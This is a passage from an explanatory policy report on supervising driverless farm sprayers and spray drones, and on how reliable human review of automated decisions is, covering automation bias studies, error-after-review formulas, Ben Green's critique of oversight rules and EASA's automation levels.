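The supervisor can use the link only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor cannot use it to correct the spraying, for example by ordering the machine to halve the dose or skip a row. This restriction is sensible for safety, because a distant person with a poor camera view could easily make matters worse by steering.

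Under the regulation, however, the link must allow these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this would prevent a supervisor from stopping a sprayer whose camera was covered in mud, which is when a stop is most needed. The drafters were presumably thinking of orders to start or move the machine. A careful manufacturer would make the sprayer stop by itself when the picture fails.

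The regulation requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor is giving orders, so people's safety does not depend on the supervisor. The machine must also work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment requires it. Few farmers will fence an orchard to this standard for one day's spraying, so most sprayers will probably rely on detection.

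An operator must also be able to stop the spray immediately from the operating position. The machine must prevent losses while spraying is stopped, so a nozzle that drips onto one spot during a long halt would be a defect. Manufacturers must test the application rate and the distribution of the product, but the provision that requires those tests does not require one for losses during a stop.

The rules deal with collisions better than with pesticide drift. A sensor that detects obstacles "in its vicinity" may not pick up a picking crew 50 metres downwind, where the pesticide might still reach them. The regulation requires the design to prevent drift, but its rules on supervision do not specify that the supervisor must receive wind data. A manufacturer could reasonably treat a change in wind as a dangerous situation that calls for an alert, and a buyer would do well to ask whether the machine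 sends one.

The regulation largely excludes tractors because they have their own approval law, but it covers machinery mounted on them. A purpose-built spraying robot therefore falls entirely under the regulation, while a self-driving tractor with a mounted sprayer falls under two sets of rules.

### The AI that detects people

The amending law that postponed the AI Act's main duties also removed AI safety systems in machinery from the Act's technical requirements, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, which follows occupational risks in Europe. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. It will therefore decide what form the AI Act's Article 14 requirements, which set out what human overseers must be able to do, will take for sprayers.

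Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the interval, giving the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the driver has to brake. The situation is worse with a driverless sprayer because nobody is on board to brake.

The gap is smaller than the article suggests. From January 2027 a sprayer without a fence must be able to detect people, whatever technology it uses, and EUROGIP points out that manufacturers can meanwhile follow standards written for the AI Act. No binding rule currently covers matters such as training data. A detector trained mostly on pictures of standing adults could miss a worker crouching under a vine, and a general duty to detect people does not specify how a manufacturer should check for that.

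### California's operator at the controls

Caleb Hampton of the California Farm Bureau reports that since 1977 California's workplace safety rules have required self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power. The law firm Haynes Boone describes an exception for equipment guided by a furrow, whose operator may walk alongside but must stay within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls.

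Hampton also describes GUSS, a driverless orchard sprayer that one person watches from a pickup truck. Whether this meets the rule depends on what counts as the vehicle's controls and how far from them a person can be while still being "stationed" at them.

Manufacturers have tried to change the rule. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected a petition from the Association of Equipment Manufacturers. Precision Farming Dealer (2022) reports that in June 2022 the board also voted 4–3 against a petition from the tractor company Monarch, which wanted to allow driverless tractors under strict safety guidelines. The board then set up an advisory committee. The agenda in the board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) includes half an hour for Bryson on pesticide equipment.

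After a year of this work, staff set out four options, ranging from allowing only small, slow-moving robots to approving each machine before use, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. Farm and technology groups objected that the staff report treats autonomy as inherently unsafe and could leave workers in lower-paid, riskier jobs. In February 2026 the lobby was still campaigning for a change, according to California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026). The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026.

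The case for keeping a driver on the machine is that a person can see, hear and smell things that a sensor may miss, and can stop it without a data connection. But the driver sits in the middle of the spray, and drivers miss things too. Bryson's slides report 110 episodes in California from 2010 to 2019 in which airblast sprayers, which blow pesticide into trees with large volumes of air, exposed 692 people. Presumably almost all of these machines had drivers. The figures give no rate per hour of spraying, so they cannot show whether a driverless machine would do better.

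A 2014 incident in Tulare County shows the limits of relying on a driver. Seventy people were harvesting in an orchard when an applicator sprayed the adjacent one, about 55 feet (17 metres) away. The applicator did not know they were there and stopped when told, but 28 of them had already become ill or soon would, and they sought care. In keeping with the 1977 rule, an operator was present and willing to stop, and lacked only the information that people were nearby.

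### Spray drones

California regulates drone pilots more closely than the drones themselves. *Pest control operations* (2023), a California Legislature bill digest, explains that anyone who flies an aircraft for pest control needs a certificate from the state's pesticide director. An apprentice may work only under the "direct and personal supervision" of a journeyman, a fully qualified pilot. This wording is stricter than the federal rule on restricted-use pesticides, under which it can be enough for the supervisor to be available.

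There are few qualified supervisors. Bryson counted 17 journeymen and 66 apprentices with drone certificates in January 2025, almost four apprentices per journeyman, compared with 12 journeymen and 29 apprentices in October 2023. The shortage may be milder than these figures suggest, because the state also had 222 journeymen certified for manned aircraft, who can spray by drone too. The bill, since signed, directs the pesticide department to create new routes to certification for commercial applicators and for farmers treating their own land.

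Aviation law, not a pesticide certificate, determines how many drones one pilot may fly at a time. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation does not apply where aviation law already covers the same safety requirements. The regulation's rules on spray distribution could still apply to the tank and nozzles, because aviation law mainly covers the aircraft.

A ground sprayer is normally safe once it has closed its nozzles and braked, but a drone that has closed its nozzles still has to hover, return or land on a limited battery, and workers may be below. The drone's first automatic action should therefore be to shut off the spray, and a landing site should be chosen before take-off.

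### Thirty metres in ten seconds

Suppose a driverless orchard sprayer is travelling at 3 metres per second (about 11 kilometres an hour). Its camera detects a person ahead, and an alert reaches a remote supervisor 2 seconds later. The supervisor takes 4 seconds to find the right screen and recognise a person, then 3 seconds to decide and press stop. The command takes another second to reach the sprayer. These times are invented, but none is obviously slow.

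In those 10 seconds the sprayer travels 3 × 10 = 30 metres before it starts to brake. The braking distance is *v*² / 2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is a steady deceleration. If the sprayer slows by 2 metres per second every second, braking adds 9 / 4 = 2.25 metres, so it stops a little over 32 metres from where it first detected the person.

California's exclusion zone around an airblast sprayer extends 100 feet (30.5 metres) in every direction. Employers may not let anyone not involved in the application enter or remain in it. In the example, a worker standing still at the edge of the zone, directly in the sprayer's path, would be hit before the machine stopped.

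More generally, a supervisor can be relied on to prevent a collision only if

*d* > *v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a* + *m*

where *d* is the distance at which the machine detects the person, *t* is the supervisor's total response time and *m* is a safety margin. If the condition fails, an automatic stop has to act first. In an orchard where the camera can see only 20 metres, with a margin of 2 metres, the supervisor would have to respond within about 5.3 seconds. An onboard system that reacted in half a second would stop the sprayer in under 4 metres.

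The alternative is to slow the machine down. With the same 20-metre view and a 10-second response, it could travel at about 1.7 metres per second and still stop in time. The California option of allowing only small, slow robots therefore makes some sense. However, 1.7 metres per second is a brisk walking pace, and would nearly double the time it takes to spray an orchard.

A machine has to detect people from farther away to prevent exposure than to prevent a collision, because the spray should be off before anyone is inside the exclusion zone. To shut off its nozzles 30.5 metres from a stationary worker, the machine has to detect the worker at 60.5 metres if it waits for the supervisor, but at 32 metres if it shuts them off automatically within half a second. If the worker is walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, these distances become 75.5 and 32.7 metres. Few sensors will reliably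 detect a person 75 metres away through rows of trees.

Droplets already in the air keep moving after either kind of stop. A droplet that takes 5 seconds to reach the ground in a 3 metre per second wind lands 15 metres downwind. Reacting faster cannot prevent this, so the operator has to allow for it in advance by keeping the sprayer further from the downwind boundary or by not spraying.

Alerts wait longer when one person supervises several machines. Suppose each sprayer sends six alerts an hour and each takes 30 seconds to deal with. With four sprayers, the supervisor is busy for 12 minutes in every hour, and an alert that arrives at a random moment waits about 4 seconds on average before the supervisor turns to it. With ten sprayers, the supervisor is busy half the time and the average wait is about 15 seconds, long enough for a sprayer to travel another 45 metres. The EU's provision on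 the supervisory function sets no maximum number of machines, so a farm would have to work out its own limit from its alert records.

### What the remote supervisor adds

An automatic stop should act first when a person, an animal or a boundary is close enough for the response time to matter, or when the connection is lost. For remote-controlled machines, the European Union requires an automatic stop if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. That time should be short, since a sprayer that waits 5 seconds for a signal travels another 15 metres.

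The supervisor is more useful for hazards that develop over minutes or that the machine cannot detect, such as wind that gradually turns towards a school. A gauge can stop the sprayer when the wind exceeds the label's limit, but wind within that limit can still carry spray towards people, and the machine may have no information about where they are. The supervisor can check which neighbouring fields have crews in them before spraying begins and call the foreman when plans change.

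The Tulare case supports this division. A person detector pointing down the sprayer's own row might well have missed harvesters behind the trees of the next orchard. A phone call before the job could have prevented the exposure, and a phone number painted on the machine would have let the harvesters reach someone who could stop it during the job. Such a number is more important on a driverless sprayer than on an ordinary one, because there is no driver to signal.

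The supervisor's other important task is deciding when to restart the machine. After an automatic stop, the supervisor has to work out whether the obstacle was a branch or a worker who has now stepped behind a trunk. This is a good reason for the EU's condition that the supervisor must be able to see the working area. If the supervisor cannot tell from the picture, somebody should go and look, since a few minutes' delay does little harm and the machine is already in its safest state.

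For a restricted-use pesticide in the United States, it would be sensible for the certified applicator, or someone that applicator has instructed for the job, to approve the restart. Restarting is a decision to continue the application, and the label may forbid application in the conditions that caused the stop. The supervisor therefore needs the label's limits, the current wind conditions and a map of the surrounding land before approving a restart.

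## Automation bias and the reliability of human review

The remote supervisor of a sprayer may watch for weeks before the machine does anything dangerous. An analyst who checks the names that Nachet, the Canadian seed tool, gives to weed seeds may confirm dozens before a wrong one appears. Both get far more practice at agreeing with the machine than at disagreeing with it.

Psychologists have studied human review of automated decisions since the 1990s, mostly with pilots, airport screeners, radiologists and students. No published experiment appears to have tested automation bias in plant health or biosecurity officers, so the evidence comes from these other groups.

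### Accepting wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission). For example, an officer might order fruit destroyed because a classifier misidentified a native moth as a quarantine pest, or pass a parcel full of succulents because the software put no red box on its X-ray image.

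Errors of omission are harder to prevent. An officer can avoid destroying the fruit by checking one moth. To catch what the software misses, though, the officer has to search every image without relying on it, which uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save.

The best-known early experiment is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half with only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today reports that the students without the computer outperformed those with it, and that the difference in response rates was large.

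*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a related study, compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. It found that errors of omission came from having the aid, not just from general carelessness. People with the aid also did modestly better on the events where it did not fail. An imperfect aid can therefore help a little in many cases and do a lot of harm in a few, so its value depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

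Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make either kind of error. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. An officer who sincerely reports checking the veins on a wasp's wing may be misremembering in the same way, so an authority should not rely on interviews to learn how carefully its staff review a machine's output.

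### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how often specialists go along with wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

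| Radiologists | Number | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. There were only five of them, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it shows how much wrong advice can hurt. It doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, or therefore whether the advice did more harm than good overall.

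The radiologists' task is quite similar to confirming a seed's name from a photograph. In both, a specialist looks at an image, sees a suggested category and decides whether to keep it. The seed analyst is probably in a worse position. The supposed AI was wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, which gave alert radiologists a chance to become suspicious. An analyst using a classifier that is wrong 5 percent of the time would have fewer such chances.

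### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss rare things when no machine is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images of overlapping photographs. When the researchers reduced the share of images containing a tool from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

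Signal detection theory explains this by separating two things that affect a search. One is how well a person can tell targets from harmless objects, which psychologists call *d*′. The other is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target, called the criterion, or *c*. A neutral criterion is zero, and a higher one means the person needs more convincing. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

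share of targets detected = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

Suppose an officer has a *d*′ of 2.3, about the same as the certified airport screeners tested in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019). With a criterion of 0.3, the officer detects 80 percent of prohibited items and wrongly flags 7 percent of harmless images. If months of harmless parcels raise the criterion to 1 without changing the officer's ability to recognise a plant in an X-ray image, the officer detects only 56 percent of prohibited items and wrongly flags less than 2 percent of harmless images.

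If 1 percent of the parcels are prohibited, the officer now makes about 2 mistakes per 100 images instead of more than 7. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the officer had improved. The stricter criterion makes sense when misses and false alarms are equally bad, but a missed pest can be far worse than an unnecessary inspection.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that when targets were rare, people mainly changed their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. The criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while the ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. Radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same effect as novices.

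The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2 to 5 percent of images. Few experiments tested rates below 1 percent, the range in which Australian mail officers work.

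Some direct evidence comes from medicine. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which mammogram readers missed 30 percent of cancers during ordinary clinical work, but only 12 percent of the same cancers when they appeared in a set where cancer was common.

Whether people spot a target depends on how often that kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Game players have less at stake than officers, but the result is worrying for plant health because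 an officer may see fruit in baggage every day but a particular quarantine beetle only once in a career.

### Alerts that officers ignore or look at too closely

Officers can also trust a machine too little. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners with simulated systems that marked possible explosives in X-ray images. One system had a false alarm rate of 20 percent, and only 30 percent of its alarms were correct. Screeners who worked with it ignored about half of the true alarms on hard-to-see targets, a pattern researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

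In the earlier parcel example, an even smaller share of the alerts was correct, so the assumption that officers would recognise 90 percent of the prohibited items in flagged images may be optimistic.

An alert can also draw attention to the wrong place. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this. The same researcher, whose name is spelled two ways, led the 2020 study. The experiment analysed results from 99 professional screeners, who each looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 images of cabin bags, with up to 15 seconds per image. A simulated detector put a red frame around anything that might be explosive. It found 75 percent of the bombs and gave a false alarm on about 7 percent of the other images.

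In a baggage-screening experiment, one group of screeners saw false alarms only on harmless bags, a second saw them only on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third saw both kinds. Screeners missed more knives when the alarm's red frame marked the wrong part of the bag, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that this could happen and they had practised with feedback on 66 images. This is a reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for, is enough to prevent it.

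Something similar could easily happen with a detector trained on fruit. It might flag a wooden ball in a parcel, and the officer might correctly decide the ball is harmless but overlook a bundle of cuttings beside it.

These results raise the question of whether a person should judge an alarm from the image. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared three arrangements: screeners with no detector, screeners who decided from the image whether each alarm was correct, and a system that sent every bag with an alarm to a further search. The last arrangement led to the best detection of explosives, with slightly more false alarms. People still had to search the bags, but they could not dismiss an alarm from the image alone.

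### Trust, workload and time pressure

Asking officers how much they trust a machine may not show whether they rely on it too much. Chavaillaz and colleagues tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students, and gave half of each group an aid that was correct 75 percent of the time. The screeners and students reported similar trust in the aid, but the screeners agreed with 76 percent of its alerts, compared with 58 percent for the students. Students who reported more trust also followed more alerts, but the screeners showed no such link.

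The aid helped the students, raising their average *d*′ from 1.15 to 1.49, but made almost no difference to the screeners (2.29 without it and 2.33 with it). Both groups nearly always agreed with the aid when it reported no target. This agreement was always correct because the aid never missed a target, so the experiment could not measure how often people make errors of omission.

The aid had no measurable effect on participants' perceived workload or time pressure. An authority should therefore not assume that software will make an officer's job easier just because it highlights things. But the session lasted about an hour, and a person may behave quite differently at the end of a week of night shifts.

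The findings on time pressure are mixed. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between time limits and the change in criterion, although experiments with short limits also tended to differ in other ways. In an experiment in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people missed fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. Some misses may therefore happen because people get used to pressing "no" and press it too quickly. A border officer would benefit from a button that brings back the previous parcel, provided the parcel is still within reach.

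### Experiments that found no special deference to machines

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people use advice when making public-sector decisions, and their results are less alarming. According to VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, they looked for two biases in three experiments. One was automation bias, which they defined as relying too much on an algorithm's advice despite evidence against it. The other was selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

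In the first experiment, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. The second experiment had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice was human or algorithmic.

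The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants in the Netherlands, shortly after a scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. It found neither bias. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. If so, the effect could fade as people forget the scandal.

These findings are compatible with the mammography results because the experiments made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a person, while Dratsch and colleagues compared correct advice with wrong advice. People could follow bad advice far too often whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The public-sector experiments are good evidence that officials do not automatically obey computers, but they do not show that officials are good at catching a computer's mistakes.

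Border officers could also use advice selectively. An officer who distrusts consignments from one country might accept every alert about them but question alerts about goods from elsewhere. The authority's records would then seem to confirm that the country's goods are riskier. Nobody appears to have tested this, but an authority could look for it by comparing how often officers reject alerts for each country of origin.

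### What probably applies to plant health officers

The tendency to miss rare targets seems the most likely to carry over to this field. Studies have found it with letters, photographs, X-ray images and mammograms, and trained professionals still show it. Officers who check X-ray images of mail for plants do almost the same job as airport screeners who look for weapons.

The evidence applies less well to pest identification. A specialist who doubts a classifier can ask for another photograph, dissect the insect or order a DNA test, whereas the radiologists had to rate the image they saw. But a specialist who is satisfied with the classifier's answer has no reason to check further, so the extra checks help only if the specialist has doubts or the procedure requires them.

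None of the experiments closely resembles a document check. A reviewer does not have to search a cluttered image to find a wrong treatment code on a certificate, and software can apply a rule about codes exactly. The flight simulator is a better comparison for remote supervision of sprayers, because both involve monitoring a machine over time.

Australia's trials of 3D scanners tested biosecurity staff, but they compared scanners, not staff responses to correct and wrong advice, so they cannot show how staff would respond to misleading alerts. They also cannot show how staff would respond to rare targets, because risk material was common in the 40-bag trials.

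An authority could run a better test without much difficulty. APHIS could show its specialists archived photographs of insects whose identity it has confirmed, along with a classifier's names for them, some deliberately changed to be wrong. Some specialists should see the photographs without names, so the test also shows whether the classifier helps.

### The error rate after review

A simple formula shows when a human check reduces errors. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *a* the share of those wrong outputs that the officer accepts, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the officer wrongly reverses. If an officer reviews every output and each one is simply right or wrong, the total error after review is

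*E* = *e* · *a* + (1 − *e*) · *r*

Suppose the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time, and officers accept 60 percent of its wrong outputs and reverse 2 percent of its correct ones. These are hypothetical values. Then

*E* = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.049

or 4.9 percent. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 500 errors and the officers correct 200 of them. But they also reverse 190 of the 9,500 correct outputs. Review removes two fifths of the machine's errors and adds nearly as many new ones, so the authority has paid for 10,000 reviews to get 10 fewer errors.

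Review reduces the number of errors only if

*r* < *e*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *e*)

With the values above, the limit is about 2.1 percent. The benefit of review depends on the machine's accuracy. If the machine's error rate falls to 2 percent and the officers behave as before, the error rate after review is about 3.2 percent, which is worse than the machine alone. If the machine's error rate is 20 percent, review reduces it to 13.6 percent. An authority that improves its software therefore needs to check whether its old review procedure still helps.

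In practice, the officers' behaviour would probably change. As the machine's errors became rarer, officers would have less reason to expect one, and *a* could rise.

The mammography results show how much damage wrongful reversals could do. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80.2 percent of cases wrongly after a wrong suggestion and 20.3 percent after a correct one. If they reviewed a machine that was wrong 5 percent of the time and made mistakes at the same rates, the final error rate would be about 23 percent. When a machine is usually right, most of the cases in which a reviewer can do harm are ones the machine got right. The error rate in an actual clinic could differ, because radiologists might trust a better machine more, and specialists can disagree about the right BI-RADS category.

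Some errors do more harm than others, however, so an authority should do the calculation separately for wrongful releases and wrongful detentions. If the 200 errors that officers correct are missed quarantine pests and the 190 they add are brief, unnecessary delays, the review is probably well worth the money. If the officers add errors by releasing infested fruit that the machine had correctly held, the review may do more harm than good.

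Override records cannot replace this calculation. In the example, officers change 390 outputs, and only slightly more than half of those changes are right. Unless someone later established the correct answers, the log would look the same whether all 390 changes were right or all were wrong. For items that the machine never shows to an officer, *a* is in effect 100 percent.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

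*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the American researcher Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, partly because of automation bias. His more original claim is that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the agency or the supplier.

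Crane cameras tested in Brisbane seem to have missed most of the contamination that officers found. An authority could install these cameras everywhere, promise that an officer would confirm each alert, and stop inspecting containers without alerts. The promise would be true and sound reassuring, but officers would have no chance to find most of the contamination.

One reply to Green is that officials do more than catch errors. They can listen to an importer, give reasons for a decision and take legal responsibility for it, and the plant health treaty requires a public officer to issue certificates for such reasons. This is a good argument for having an official, but it doesn't answer Green's main point, because an official can be fully accountable for a decision and still be bad at noticing the software's mistakes.

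Green may be too pessimistic about people. The very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in almost half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, and students became better at finding guns and knives when they had an aid. Human review evidently works sometimes, which strengthens the case for measuring it in each setting.

A more practical worry is that agencies might respond to Green's criticism by removing the officers and keeping the faulty software. He does not recommend this. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt it.

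Australia's Parliament can disallow a determination under the biosecurity law, which is something like the approval stage Green proposes, but without published error rates Parliament has little evidence to judge by. Green's demand for evidence seems right wherever an authority relies mainly on an officer's review to catch the software's mistakes. Requiring that evidence for every minor use, such as a program that sends a questionnaire to a ship, would be expensive, and mistakes there do less harm.

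### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy for ignored alerts is to give officers less discretion. In baggage screening, searching every flagged bag worked better than letting screeners judge the alarm on screen. Hügli and colleagues also recommend clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of a system's alarms are correct. An authority could, for instance, require officers to open every parcel flagged for live plants but let them decide which alerts for wooden goods to act on. Mandatory opening leads to more needless openings, so it suits alerts for which a miss would have serious consequences.

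Many airports add test images to the X-rays that baggage screeners check during their normal work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains how software projects pre-recorded pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. Screeners see targets more often and get feedback, and managers can measure their performance. A biosecurity agency could do the same with images of fruit, cuttings and seeds that are visible in X-rays.

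The evidence that test images improve detection is encouraging but not strong. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes one research group's seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection more than having two people screen each case.

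Test images are useful for measurement even if they don't make officers more attentive. An authority can plant wrong machine outputs and count how many its officers accept to estimate *a* in the formula. It needs enough of them for the estimate to be reasonably precise. If officers accept 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 percent. If they accept 60 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50 to 70 percent. The authority can estimate *r* in the same way by planting correct outputs with known answers. Some test images should contain a prohibited item that the machine has not flagged, because otherwise officers will learn only to question its alerts.

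Feedback can backfire when targets are rare, because nearly all of it confirms that there was nothing to find, and people learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in people's criterion was about one standard deviation larger when they learned the result after every image, although this estimate is imprecise. Summaries after a block of images had no reliable effect, but this evidence came from a single publication.

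In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues discuss, researchers exaggerated how many targets participants were missing, and participants then reported too many targets. An authority could hardly deceive its own officers this way, but it could tell them when random inspections of cleared goods find pests. Officers otherwise almost never hear about these real misses.

It makes sense to ask officers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice, because the advice then cannot influence that judgement. The authority can also see how often officers change their minds after seeing the advice, and whether the changes are improvements. However, none of the baggage or mammography experiments described here tested this procedure. It takes more time, and it does not make officers better at finding rare targets, because they still expect to find nothing. It is most suitable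 for a small number of serious cases, such as an identification that would lead to the destruction of a shipment.

The findings on using two people conflict. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that pairs missed fewer targets than individuals in a laboratory version of mammogram reading, but having two searchers work together did not help in the earlier set of seven. A second person adds less if both have seen the same advice. Dividing the targets between people seems more promising, because people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type. At a mail centre, one officer could look for fruit and meat while another looked for live plants.

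Telling officers that they are accountable may not help much. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to create that feeling by making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more, in which case adding accountability to an officer's job description would change little.

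In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing users the system's confidence score. This could help with familiar cases, but not with a species missing from the classifier's training data, because the score can be just as high for that species.

Little direct evidence in this literature supports job rotation or caseload limits. Huegli and colleagues note that European rules require airport screeners to take a break of at least 10 minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not show how much the breaks improve detection or whether the same interval would suit someone identifying insects.

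A caseload limit is still justified because proper checks take time. If checking an identification properly takes 4 minutes and an officer has 400 minutes a day for checks, the officer can do 100. An authority that assigns 300 allows 80 seconds for each, and no training or test image will make up for the missing time. The authority should either hire more officers or choose which 100 identifications the officer will check and acknowledge that nobody has reviewed the other 200.

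## How aviation, medicine and process industries set the human's role

An authority whose officers can properly check only a third of its identifications needs to know how much it can rely on those checks. Other safety-critical fields answer the same question in different ways. European aviation rules define the human's role by how much authority the machine has. Medical regulators look at evidence about one stated use, and engineers at chemical plants estimate how often the person will fail.

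### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. At a mail centre, for example, a scanner does nearly all of the first stage and a detection algorithm does part of the second, but an officer still chooses which parcels to open and opens them.

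The model uses a ten-step scale for choosing and acting. At step 1 the person does everything, and at step 10 the computer does everything and ignores the person. The middle steps are the most relevant to border control. At step 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At step 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time.

Steps 5 and 6 look alike when there are enough staff, because an officer checks each case under both. When staff are short, goods are held under step 5 but enter the country without that check under step 6. Britain's Timed-Out Decision Contingency Feature, which clears goods if no official has decided in time, is close to step 6.

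Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation for each machine. Designers would first consider how a level would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the machine was and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Doctors who routinely use AI may lose some of their own skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4 percent of examinations, compared with 28.4 percent before they had started using AI. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something other than AI may explain the drop. Seed analysts might also lose some of their skill if software named most of their seeds.

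### The European aviation agency's AI levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its AI levels on these four stages. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The levels differ in how much authority the person keeps. Most of the examples below are EASA's own.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person can do | Example |
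|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Make every decision | Software highlights the runway in a camera image |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Make every decision | Software suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Decides or acts under the person's direction | Cross-check every decision and intervene in every action | The system decides to land, but the pilot can still abort the landing |
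| 2B | Makes some decisions fairly independently | Intervene in every action | A virtual co-pilot manages the speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Override selected decisions after an alert | An operator watches a fleet of drones and ends one flight after a warning |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Nothing, as nobody is involved | A drone flies with no operator |

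A system's level is the highest that any of its functions reaches, so a company cannot classify its product by its lowest-level function. A developer who is unsure must assume the higher level. The levels apply only to systems that use machine learning, so a program that follows fixed rules has no AI level, no matter how many decisions it makes.

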